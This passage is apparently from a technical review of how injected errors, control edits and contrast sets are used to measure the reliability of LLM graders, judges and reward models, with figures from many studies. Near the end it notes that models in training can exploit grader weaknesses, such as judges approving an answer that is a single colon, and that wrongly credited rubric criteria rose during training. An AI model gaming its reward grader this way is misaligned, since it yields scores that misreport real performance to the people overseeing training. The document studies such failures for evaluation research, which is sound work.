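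| Detector | Real errors found | Correct reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 of 20 | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on injected errors | 20 of 20 | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 of 20 | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on injected errors | 16 of 20 | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 of 20 | 0.3% |

These results are fairly good evidence that the large trained detector wasn't relying on a machine-written style alone. Trained on the same conference's reviews, Qwen3-32B caught 85% of the injected errors in reviews from the second conference. If it had needed a trace to catch them, it should have caught fewer real errors, but it caught all 20. With only 20 cases, though, its true catch rate for real errors could be as low as about 83%.

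The benefit of the training is less clear. The same model already found 19 of the 20 errors before training, so training mainly reduced false alarms. The trained detector still flagged 272 reviews to find 20 errors. In a separate check of 200 passages it had flagged in other reviews, experts confirmed only 11 errors. Some false alarms occurred because a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review. Claude Opus 4.7 missed three errors but raised only about three false alarms, which would make it the better choice for many purposes.

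An earlier study, *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), had a less reassuring result when it tested detectors on errors by other injectors. It had six models write false replies in conversations and trained a separate detector on each model's output. The detectors averaged an F1 of 0.938 on errors by their own injector, but 0.846 on errors by the others. They had apparently learned something specific to the injector, although differences in difficulty could also have contributed. The injectors were models from 2023 and 2024, and the false replies included nonsense and irrelevant content, so the figures may not hold for subtler edits by current models.

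### A trace that training did not measurably exploit

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, tested separately for a trace and a shortcut in GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training models by reinforcement learning. The builders removed a passage from a real text, used it as the correct option, and had a language model write the wrong ones. A model trained on these questions could learn to choose the option that sounds least machine-written.

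For the first part of the audit, Xin measured five surface features of each option: the share of rare words, the variation in word length, the variation in sentence length, the mix of characters and the mix of parts of speech. A classifier given only these five numbers had an AUROC of 0.562 over about 315,000 options. The AUROC was 0.584 in mathematics, 0.583 in other sciences and 0.416 in programming.

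In all ten programming questions that Xin read, the wrong options were copies of the correct code with a single change, such as "<" turned into ">". The programming questions are therefore the only part of the data that clearly consists of edited correct answers, and such small edits leave the five features almost unchanged.

A score below 0.5 is still odd, since a classifier should score about 0.5 on two identical groups. Near-copies of the same code with opposite labels in the training and test data may explain it, because they would mislead a classifier that memorizes individual examples. A simpler classifier scored 0.503.

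The second part tested whether a model learns to use the trace during training. Xin trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the original questions and another on a control version in which a model had paraphrased both the correct and the wrong options. This removed the contrast between human and machine text. For code, the paraphrasing model could only rename variables and change formatting and comments, because a free rewrite might have repaired the error.

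Both copies then answered 900 new questions in three forms:

| Training data | Original options | All options paraphrased | One original wrong option put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Paraphrased | 29.9% | 23.3% | 20.7% |

Xin measures exploitation as the drop from the second column of scores to the third, on the assumption that the original wrong option should attract a model that relies on the trace. The drop was 2.1 points for the model trained on the original data and 2.7 points for the control, so there was no sign of extra exploitation.

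One weakness of this measure is that the option Xin put back was also written by a machine, so a model that had learned to prefer human text would not clearly favor it. The drop from the first column to the second is easier to interpret, because paraphrasing removes the human text that such a model would rely on. It was 7.1 points for the model trained on the original data and 6.6 for the control. With 900 questions, this half-point difference is far too small to matter, so the comparison also gives no evidence of a shortcut.

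This result is weak evidence that longer training would not produce a shortcut. Each model trained once, for only 60 steps, and guessing would have given 25%. Models that had barely learned to answer the questions may not have had time to learn a shortcut either. The trace was also faint, and the models were choosing answers rather than grading them. A reward model trained for much longer on pairs like HaluEval's would have far more opportunity to learn a shortcut.

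### Making the two answers more alike

Builders can try to remove traces before anyone trains or tests a grader. One method is style alignment, which gives the injector a description of how the correct answers are written. Xie and colleagues had a model summarise the style of the correct answers in batches and merge the summaries into a short list of guidelines on matters such as length and tone. They then added the list to the injector's prompt.

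Style alignment brought the false replies between 7% and 12% closer to the correct ones on a combined measure of textual distance. It also made them slightly harder to detect, with the average F1 falling from 0.917 to 0.908. The small drop suggests either that style differences had contributed little to detection or that the guidelines removed only some of them. Detectors trained on the aligned replies did better on other conversation tasks than detectors trained without style alignment (0.867 against 0.824), but worse on errors inserted by other injectors (0.846 against 0.867).

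Using several injectors helped more with that last problem. Detectors trained on a mixture of style-aligned errors scored 0.878 on errors by injectors they had not seen, even though the amount of training data was the same. A mixture makes any one model's habits a less reliable clue, but it can't remove habits that all the models share. Removing those would require changing the correct answers too.

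Paraphrasing both answers does this, as in Xin's control version. But a paraphrase can change the meaning. Accuracy fell by almost seven points even for the model that had trained on paraphrased questions, so the paraphrasing may have made some questions harder or damaged their correct options. Both the seed solution and the corrupted answer therefore need a new label check after paraphrasing.

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* recommends a simpler rule, which is to have the same author write the correct and wrong options from the same source and with the same sampling settings. This avoids a pairing like HellaSwag's. But PHANTOM's answers share an author and still differ greatly in length, so a builder who follows the rule should still test for traces.

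### Measuring the effect with harmless edits

If some traces remain, a tester can measure how much they affect a particular grader by comparing how often it flags different versions of the same answers. The grader's own explanations are not enough. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) changed superficial cues under controlled conditions and found that judges often base their decisions on reasons they don't acknowledge.

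A test should at least include untouched answers. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, injected errors into 416 records of AI agents doing clinical tasks and compared each with its correct counterpart. When the judges were given only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records. Some of the errors left the final answer unchanged, so the judges could not detect them. Without the correct records, a tester might have concluded that the judges caught about half of these errors.

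Untouched answers don't reveal the effect of the rewriting, however. For that the tester needs a **control edit**, a harmless change made by the same injector in the same place and of about the same size. For the pen solution, the three versions of the second line could be:

| Version | Second line |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups. |
| Control edit | Dividing twelve by three gives 4 groups. |
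| Injected error | Dividing twelve by three gives 5 groups. |

Suppose a grader flags 10% of the untouched answers, 25% of the control edits and 80% of the injected errors. The control edits leave the answers correct, so the 15-point increase over untouched answers comes from the rewriting. The errors add another 55 points. If the two effects add up, the grader would flag 10 + 55 = 65% of the same errors in text without traces of rewriting.

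This may be too pessimistic, because the trace makes no difference when the grader would have found the error anyway. Suppose instead that noticing the error and reacting to the rewriting are independent. If s is the chance of noticing the error, then

0.80 = 1 − (1 − 0.25)(1 − s)

so s is about 0.73. Without the trace, the grader would flag 1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.73), or about 76%. The figures therefore suggest a catch rate of between 65% and 76% on these errors without the trace, instead of 80%. With 200 answers in each group, the estimate of 15 points would itself have a margin of error of about seven points.

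The method also works for a reward model that compares two answers. The model should prefer the untouched answer to its control edit about half the time. If it prefers the untouched answer in 70% of pairs, the rewriting alone influences its choice.

A control edit captures only the traces of rewriting. A model asked to insert an error may also add an excuse or write more confidently, which it would not be expected to do in a control edit, so the real effect of the traces can be larger than the measured one. The tester also has to check that the control edits are harmless. *HalluPeer*'s pipeline discarded rewritten sentences whose meaning had not changed, and these could have served as control edits. Running the detector on them would have shown whether it reacts to machine-written text.

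For some errors, an even stricter control is to change the question and keep the answer the same. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* describes such contrast sets, in which changing the question changes which answer is correct. In version (b) of the pen solution, each pen costs 2 dollars and twelve cost 24. This is wrong if the pens in the question are three for 2 dollars, and right if they are 2 dollars each. Because the answer is identical in both cases, so is any trace in it. A grader that rejects the answer under the first question and accepts it under the second must have taken the question into account.

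## What a rubric grader's result on injected errors shows

Developers can use injected errors to check whether a rubric grader takes off points, and for the right step, before they use its scores as rewards. Suppose the rubric for the pen problem has separate points for the setup, the division and the final answer. Version (c), which has 12 ÷ 3 = 5 but still gives the correct final answer of 8 dollars, should lose only the division point. If the grader takes off the final-answer point instead, it has lowered the score without identifying the error.

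### Edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not

The Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues released in March 2026, makes several versions of answers whose correct verdict is known. In one version, a model rewrites the answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric but keeps its topic and structure. In others, the control edits, the model changes only the layout, wording or length. A second model checks the results, and people can edit or reject them before they go to a judge. The harness also submits unaltered copies to measure how much verdicts vary when the answer stays the same.

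The table shows how often four judges gave the expected verdict, on average, on two sets of answers to harmful requests:

| Version of the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered copies | 83.3% | 68.2% |
| Layout changed (three ways) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% |
| Paraphrased | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Lengthened | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | 50.0% | 63.3% |

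On FORTRESS, the judges did worst on the rewrites that should have changed their verdict. On HarmBench, layout changes hurt the judges' performance most. The judges also scored well below 100% on unaltered copies, so the edits can't explain every failure.

The tests are too small to compare the judges with one another. On the FORTRESS rewrites, the judges' scores ranged from 30% to 70%. Each test had ten answers, so four judges that were each right half the time could easily show the same spread.

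Dev and colleagues edited 32 records of AI agents at work, 16 to break the rubric and 16 to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 correctly, but Opus 4.5 missed five violations and wrongly rejected one good record, while Gemini missed two and wrongly rejected four. People had to change 14 of the 16 records with violations before using them, mainly because of safety guardrails in GPT-4o, which made the original edits.

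The harness uses the same few kinds of edit for every rubric. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that this can't work in general. Layout is irrelevant to whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it matters for professionalism. Extra detail should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage. In their system, an agent reads the grader's instructions and designs tests to suit them. Other models then check whether each test fits the grader's purpose, whether the edited text contains the intended change, and whether the score should move as predicted.

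Ludwick and Hsiao ran both systems on graders of five qualities. The harness found no faults in the graders of professionalism and toxicity, but *SANE* found faults in both. For faithfulness, they also ranked 11 judge models by their results on each system's tests and compared each ranking with the models' results on human-labelled data. The rank correlation was 0.85 for *SANE* and 0.10 for the harness. With only 11 models, the harness's true correlation could be considerably higher, and *SANE*'s own developers ran the comparison. Even so, when the harness finds no faults in a grader, its tests may have missed them.

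### Using missed errors to repair a rubric

Yang and colleagues, who published Mubric in September 2026, use injected errors to improve the rubric itself. They first had a model compare the better and worse answers to 1,000 tasks and list what was wrong with the worse ones. From these faults they derived 201 reusable error recipes, such as leaving out required content or breaking a chain of reasoning. For each new task, the system then works as follows:

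1. One model writes a rubric from the task description, and another writes a good reference answer.
2. The injector applies each suitable recipe to a separate copy of the reference answer, and a checking model discards failed attempts.
3. The judge scores the reference answer and each altered copy from 0 to 4 on every criterion. The weighted total runs from 0 to 100.
4. An error counts as caught if the total falls by at least 8 points or any one criterion by at least 2. If neither happens, the judge scores the answers three more times and the majority result decides.
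5. Another model uses the missed errors to clarify a criterion, change its weight or add a new one.
6. The judge scores the same answers again, and the system keeps the new rubric only if it penalises the errors better.

A grader that gives every answer zero can't pass this test, because the altered copy has to score lower than the reference.

A missed error can result from the judge as well as the rubric. In one example, the task was to estimate how many words people speak each day. The injector changed 130 × 60 = 7,800 to 78,000 but left the final estimate at 47 trillion. The rubric already required "no major calculation errors", yet the judge gave the altered answer full marks. Under a revised rubric that explicitly required correct intermediate calculations, the judge gave 0 out of 4 on that criterion, and the total fell from 100 to 82.35. The test result therefore applies to this rubric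 with this judge, since a stronger judge might have caught the error under the original wording.

The judge's explanation was that 6 billion times 78,000 does not equal 47 trillion. The explanation didn't include the fact that 130 × 60 is not 78,000. The judge had detected the same kind of mismatch as in version (c) of the pen solution, and might have missed the false product if the injector had carried it through to the final answer.

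The rule for a catch also doesn't require the judge to take points off under the criterion the error affects. In another example, the injector added a false claim about sesame oil to a tahini recipe. The judge marked the recipe down under a new criterion for factual accuracy, but it also took a point off for ingredient quantities, which the injector hadn't changed. A two-point drop for ingredient quantities alone would have counted as a catch.

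Yang and colleagues then had two judge models use the finished rubrics to choose the better answer in each of 703 new pairs. The judges chose correctly 57.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the best of six other methods. With one of the judges, the initial rubrics scored 47.9% and the revised ones 51.8%. Asking a model to improve the rubrics without showing it any missed errors lowered the score to 45.4%.

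This suggests that the injected errors exposed gaps in the rubrics that also matter for other answers. Some of the new pairs came from RM-Bench, where the wrong answers also contain injected errors, but the revised rubrics did better on all four sets of pairs from another benchmark too. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because some of it may come from breaking ties. Guessing would give 50%, so the scores below that suggest ties counted as wrong choices. If a fifth of the pairs had tied under the initial rubrics, breaking those ties at random would have added ten percentage points.

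### Altering the sources instead of the answer

In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (July 2026), Selvam and Ghosh alter the passages an answer is based on and leave the answer unchanged. The method tests judges on a single criterion, whether an answer contradicts its sources.

An injector chooses a claim that the answer depends on and rewrites every passage that supports it. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games becomes a 35% rise. Another model answers the question from the altered passages, and the judge compares this answer with the original passages. An answer that faithfully reports 35% is therefore wrong. Nobody told the answering model to make a mistake or edit a correct answer, so its text should lack the traces that such instructions leave.

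Each alteration has to pass five checks:

- The new value is of the same kind as the old one and fits the sentence.
- The change would alter a faithful answer.
- Every rewritten passage supports the new claim, and none still supports the old one.
- The old value and any clues to it are gone.
- The original passages contradict the new claim.

Of 300 alterations, 275 passed. Three models, from OpenAI, xAI and Google, then wrote answers and judged their own and each other's. They caught between 78% and 91% of the answers that had adopted the false claim, depending on the writer and the judge. Selvam and Ghosh mainly wanted to know whether judges are lenient towards their own answers. On the same answers, the model that had written them caught 0.5 percentage points fewer errors than the other two, a difference well within what chance could produce.

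Across all the judges, the miss rate was 16.9% (232 of 1,371 verdicts) and the apparent false rejection rate was 19.2% (209 of 1,087). The second figure is misleading because the labels record only whether an answer adopted the planted claim, while the judges had to report any error. One person reviewed 25 of the apparent false rejections and found no clear false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear.

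The miss rate may be too high as well. In three of nine apparent misses, the answer hadn't adopted the planted claim. If a third of all the misses were like this, the miss rate would be about 12%, though nine cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

The judges also had to cite a passage and state the wrong claim. When they reported an error, they cited one of the altered passages at least 94% of the time. This is a fairly easy test because the altered passages were the ones most relevant to the question. Their statements of the wrong claim contained the planted value 71% to 84% of the time, and some of the rest were paraphrases.

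### Why a catch rate needs a second figure

A grader that rejects every answer catches every injected error, but it would be useless as a source of rewards because all answers would earn the same reward. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM has a milder form of this problem, since it missed 2.0% of corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi took these figures from El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, who needed both error rates to correct rewards during training. They set aside a fifth of GSM8K's training problems and corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers. The reward model then scored all the answers, and a positive score counted as acceptance. If r is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the corrected reward is

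(r − miss rate) / (1 − miss rate − false rejection rate)

With AceMath's rates, the corrected reward is about 1.67 for an accepted answer and about −0.03 for a rejected one, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. The correction is impossible for a grader that rejects everything, because the denominator is then zero.

The table compares AceMath with a second reward model from the same paper. The last two columns show what share of the accepted answers would be correct, depending on how good the model in training is:

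| Grader | Catch rate | False rejection rate | J | If half of all answers are correct | If one in twenty is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | None accepted | None accepted |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 98.0% | 39.2% | 0.588 | 97% | 62% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 78.4% | 32.4% | 0.460 | 76% | 14% |

AceMath has the higher false rejection rate of the two reward models but scores better on every other measure in the table. Yet El Mansouri and colleagues got worse results when they trained models with AceMath than with the other reward model. Without the correction, Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% on GSM8K with AceMath's rewards and 64.0% with the other model's, while Qwen3-0.6B reached 70.9% and 72.6%. The experiments used a single random seed, and they provide no evidence that AceMath's better results on corrupted answers led to better training.

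One possible reason is that a changed number in a school problem is a poor stand-in for the mistakes a small model makes by itself. Another is the cut-off at zero, which is arbitrary if only differences between scores have meaning. A lower cut-off would have made AceMath reject fewer correct answers and accept more wrong ones. The 39.2% therefore describes AceMath with this cut-off, and AceMath might have done much better in a comparison of pairs.

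The size of the test is also uncertain. The paper says it used 747 answers of each kind, but the second model's rates, printed as 0.2157 and 0.3235, match 22 and 33 out of 102, and no whole number out of 747 gives either rate. If the sample was 102, AceMath missed two wrong answers, and its true miss rate could be as high as 7%.

### What a report should include

The miss rate and the false rejection rate should be reported together. Mahmud's hardware reviewers, for example, missed few bugs but rejected about a fifth of the correct designs. *RubricCraft* (2026) also uses both rates to assess a rubric, instead of the single score that software engineers use in mutation testing.

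Both rates should also be broken down by error type. Ghafouri tested the original grader of a clinical benchmark, which caught 91% of the injected errors but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. The overall rate doesn't show that these records account for practically all of the grader's misses and that it caught nearly every error of the other types. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the errors and a majority vote of the language-model judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, because they missed different errors.

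Readers also need to know which injector and prompt produced the errors. Otherwise they can't tell whether a catch rate of 90% refers to altered digits or to plausible misreadings.

Finally, the report should include how often the grader identified the actual fault. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) count a fault as caught only if the judge identifies it. They plant faults in diagrams of software systems, for instance by removing the class "Library", and have the judge list what is wrong. A program then compares each item on the list with a description of the planted fault, and at least one item must be similar enough in meaning.

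A judge can improve its chances under this rule by flagging everything as a problem. Delcourt and colleagues therefore had people check the judges' flags on ten unaltered diagrams. The judges raised 428 flags in 60 reviews, about seven per review. For the best model, GPT-5.3-codex, 64% of the flags were justified, compared with 32% for the weakest. The people checking initially agreed on only 65% of the flags, so these percentages are uncertain.

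If a grader will supply rewards, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on answers from the model being trained, at the start and end of training. They cite an experiment with medical rubrics and a weak judge, in which the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% as training went on.

### Whether failing says more than passing

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) argues that small, deliberate changes to test items can show that a model fails but can't confirm that it succeeds, because no set of changes covers every case. It notes that other test sets have the same limitation.

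A low catch rate is more conclusive than a high one for another reason when the errors are injected. If injected errors are easier to catch than natural ones, the catch rate is an upper limit on how well the grader will do in use. A grader that catches 60% of injected errors will probably catch no more than 60% of natural ones, which is enough to rule it out for many purposes, but one that catches 98% could still do much worse in use. This reasoning doesn't hold if the injector was trained against the grader, since its errors may be harder to catch than natural ones.

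In Ghafouri's study, the clinical benchmark grader's failure on injected errors was informative, because the grader had also accepted unaltered agent runs with much the same kind of error. Of the 587 unaltered runs it had accepted, the rule-based checker flagged nine. In all nine, the agent had rightly placed no order but had not looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision.

Passing a test on injected errors is less informative than failing one, partly because a model in training can find weaknesses in the grader that the injected errors would not cover. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approve an answer consisting of a single colon. Prompting a model for plausible errors would never produce such an answer.

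The main reason to doubt a grader's failures is that the labels may be wrong. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had one small model write two answers, one that met a medical criterion and one that violated it. A second small model, acting as judge, changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The researchers acknowledge that faulty answers may have contributed. But to explain the whole result, about 62% of the pairs would have to be faulty, which seems too many for a set that had passed a check. When the researchers instead kept the answers fixed and reversed the criterion, the judge changed its verdict in 17% of cases for one set of answers and 32% for another.

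The choice of label check can more than double a measured failure rate. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests whether automatically written rubrics reward answers that go beyond the available evidence. With the same answers and scores, the failure rate was 33.3% under one way of verifying the answers and 75.6% under another. A failure rate of a few per cent could therefore come entirely from bad labels, as the formula for harmless edits also implies. A rate of 50% is much harder to attribute to bad labels if the label check was sound.

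Failures are also easier to verify than passes, because each one comes with an answer that the tester can read. In Selvam and Ghosh's review, six of the nine apparent misses were real. But reading only the misses would make the grader look too good, since some of its apparent catches may be correct answers that it wrongly rejected. The tester should read a sample of both.
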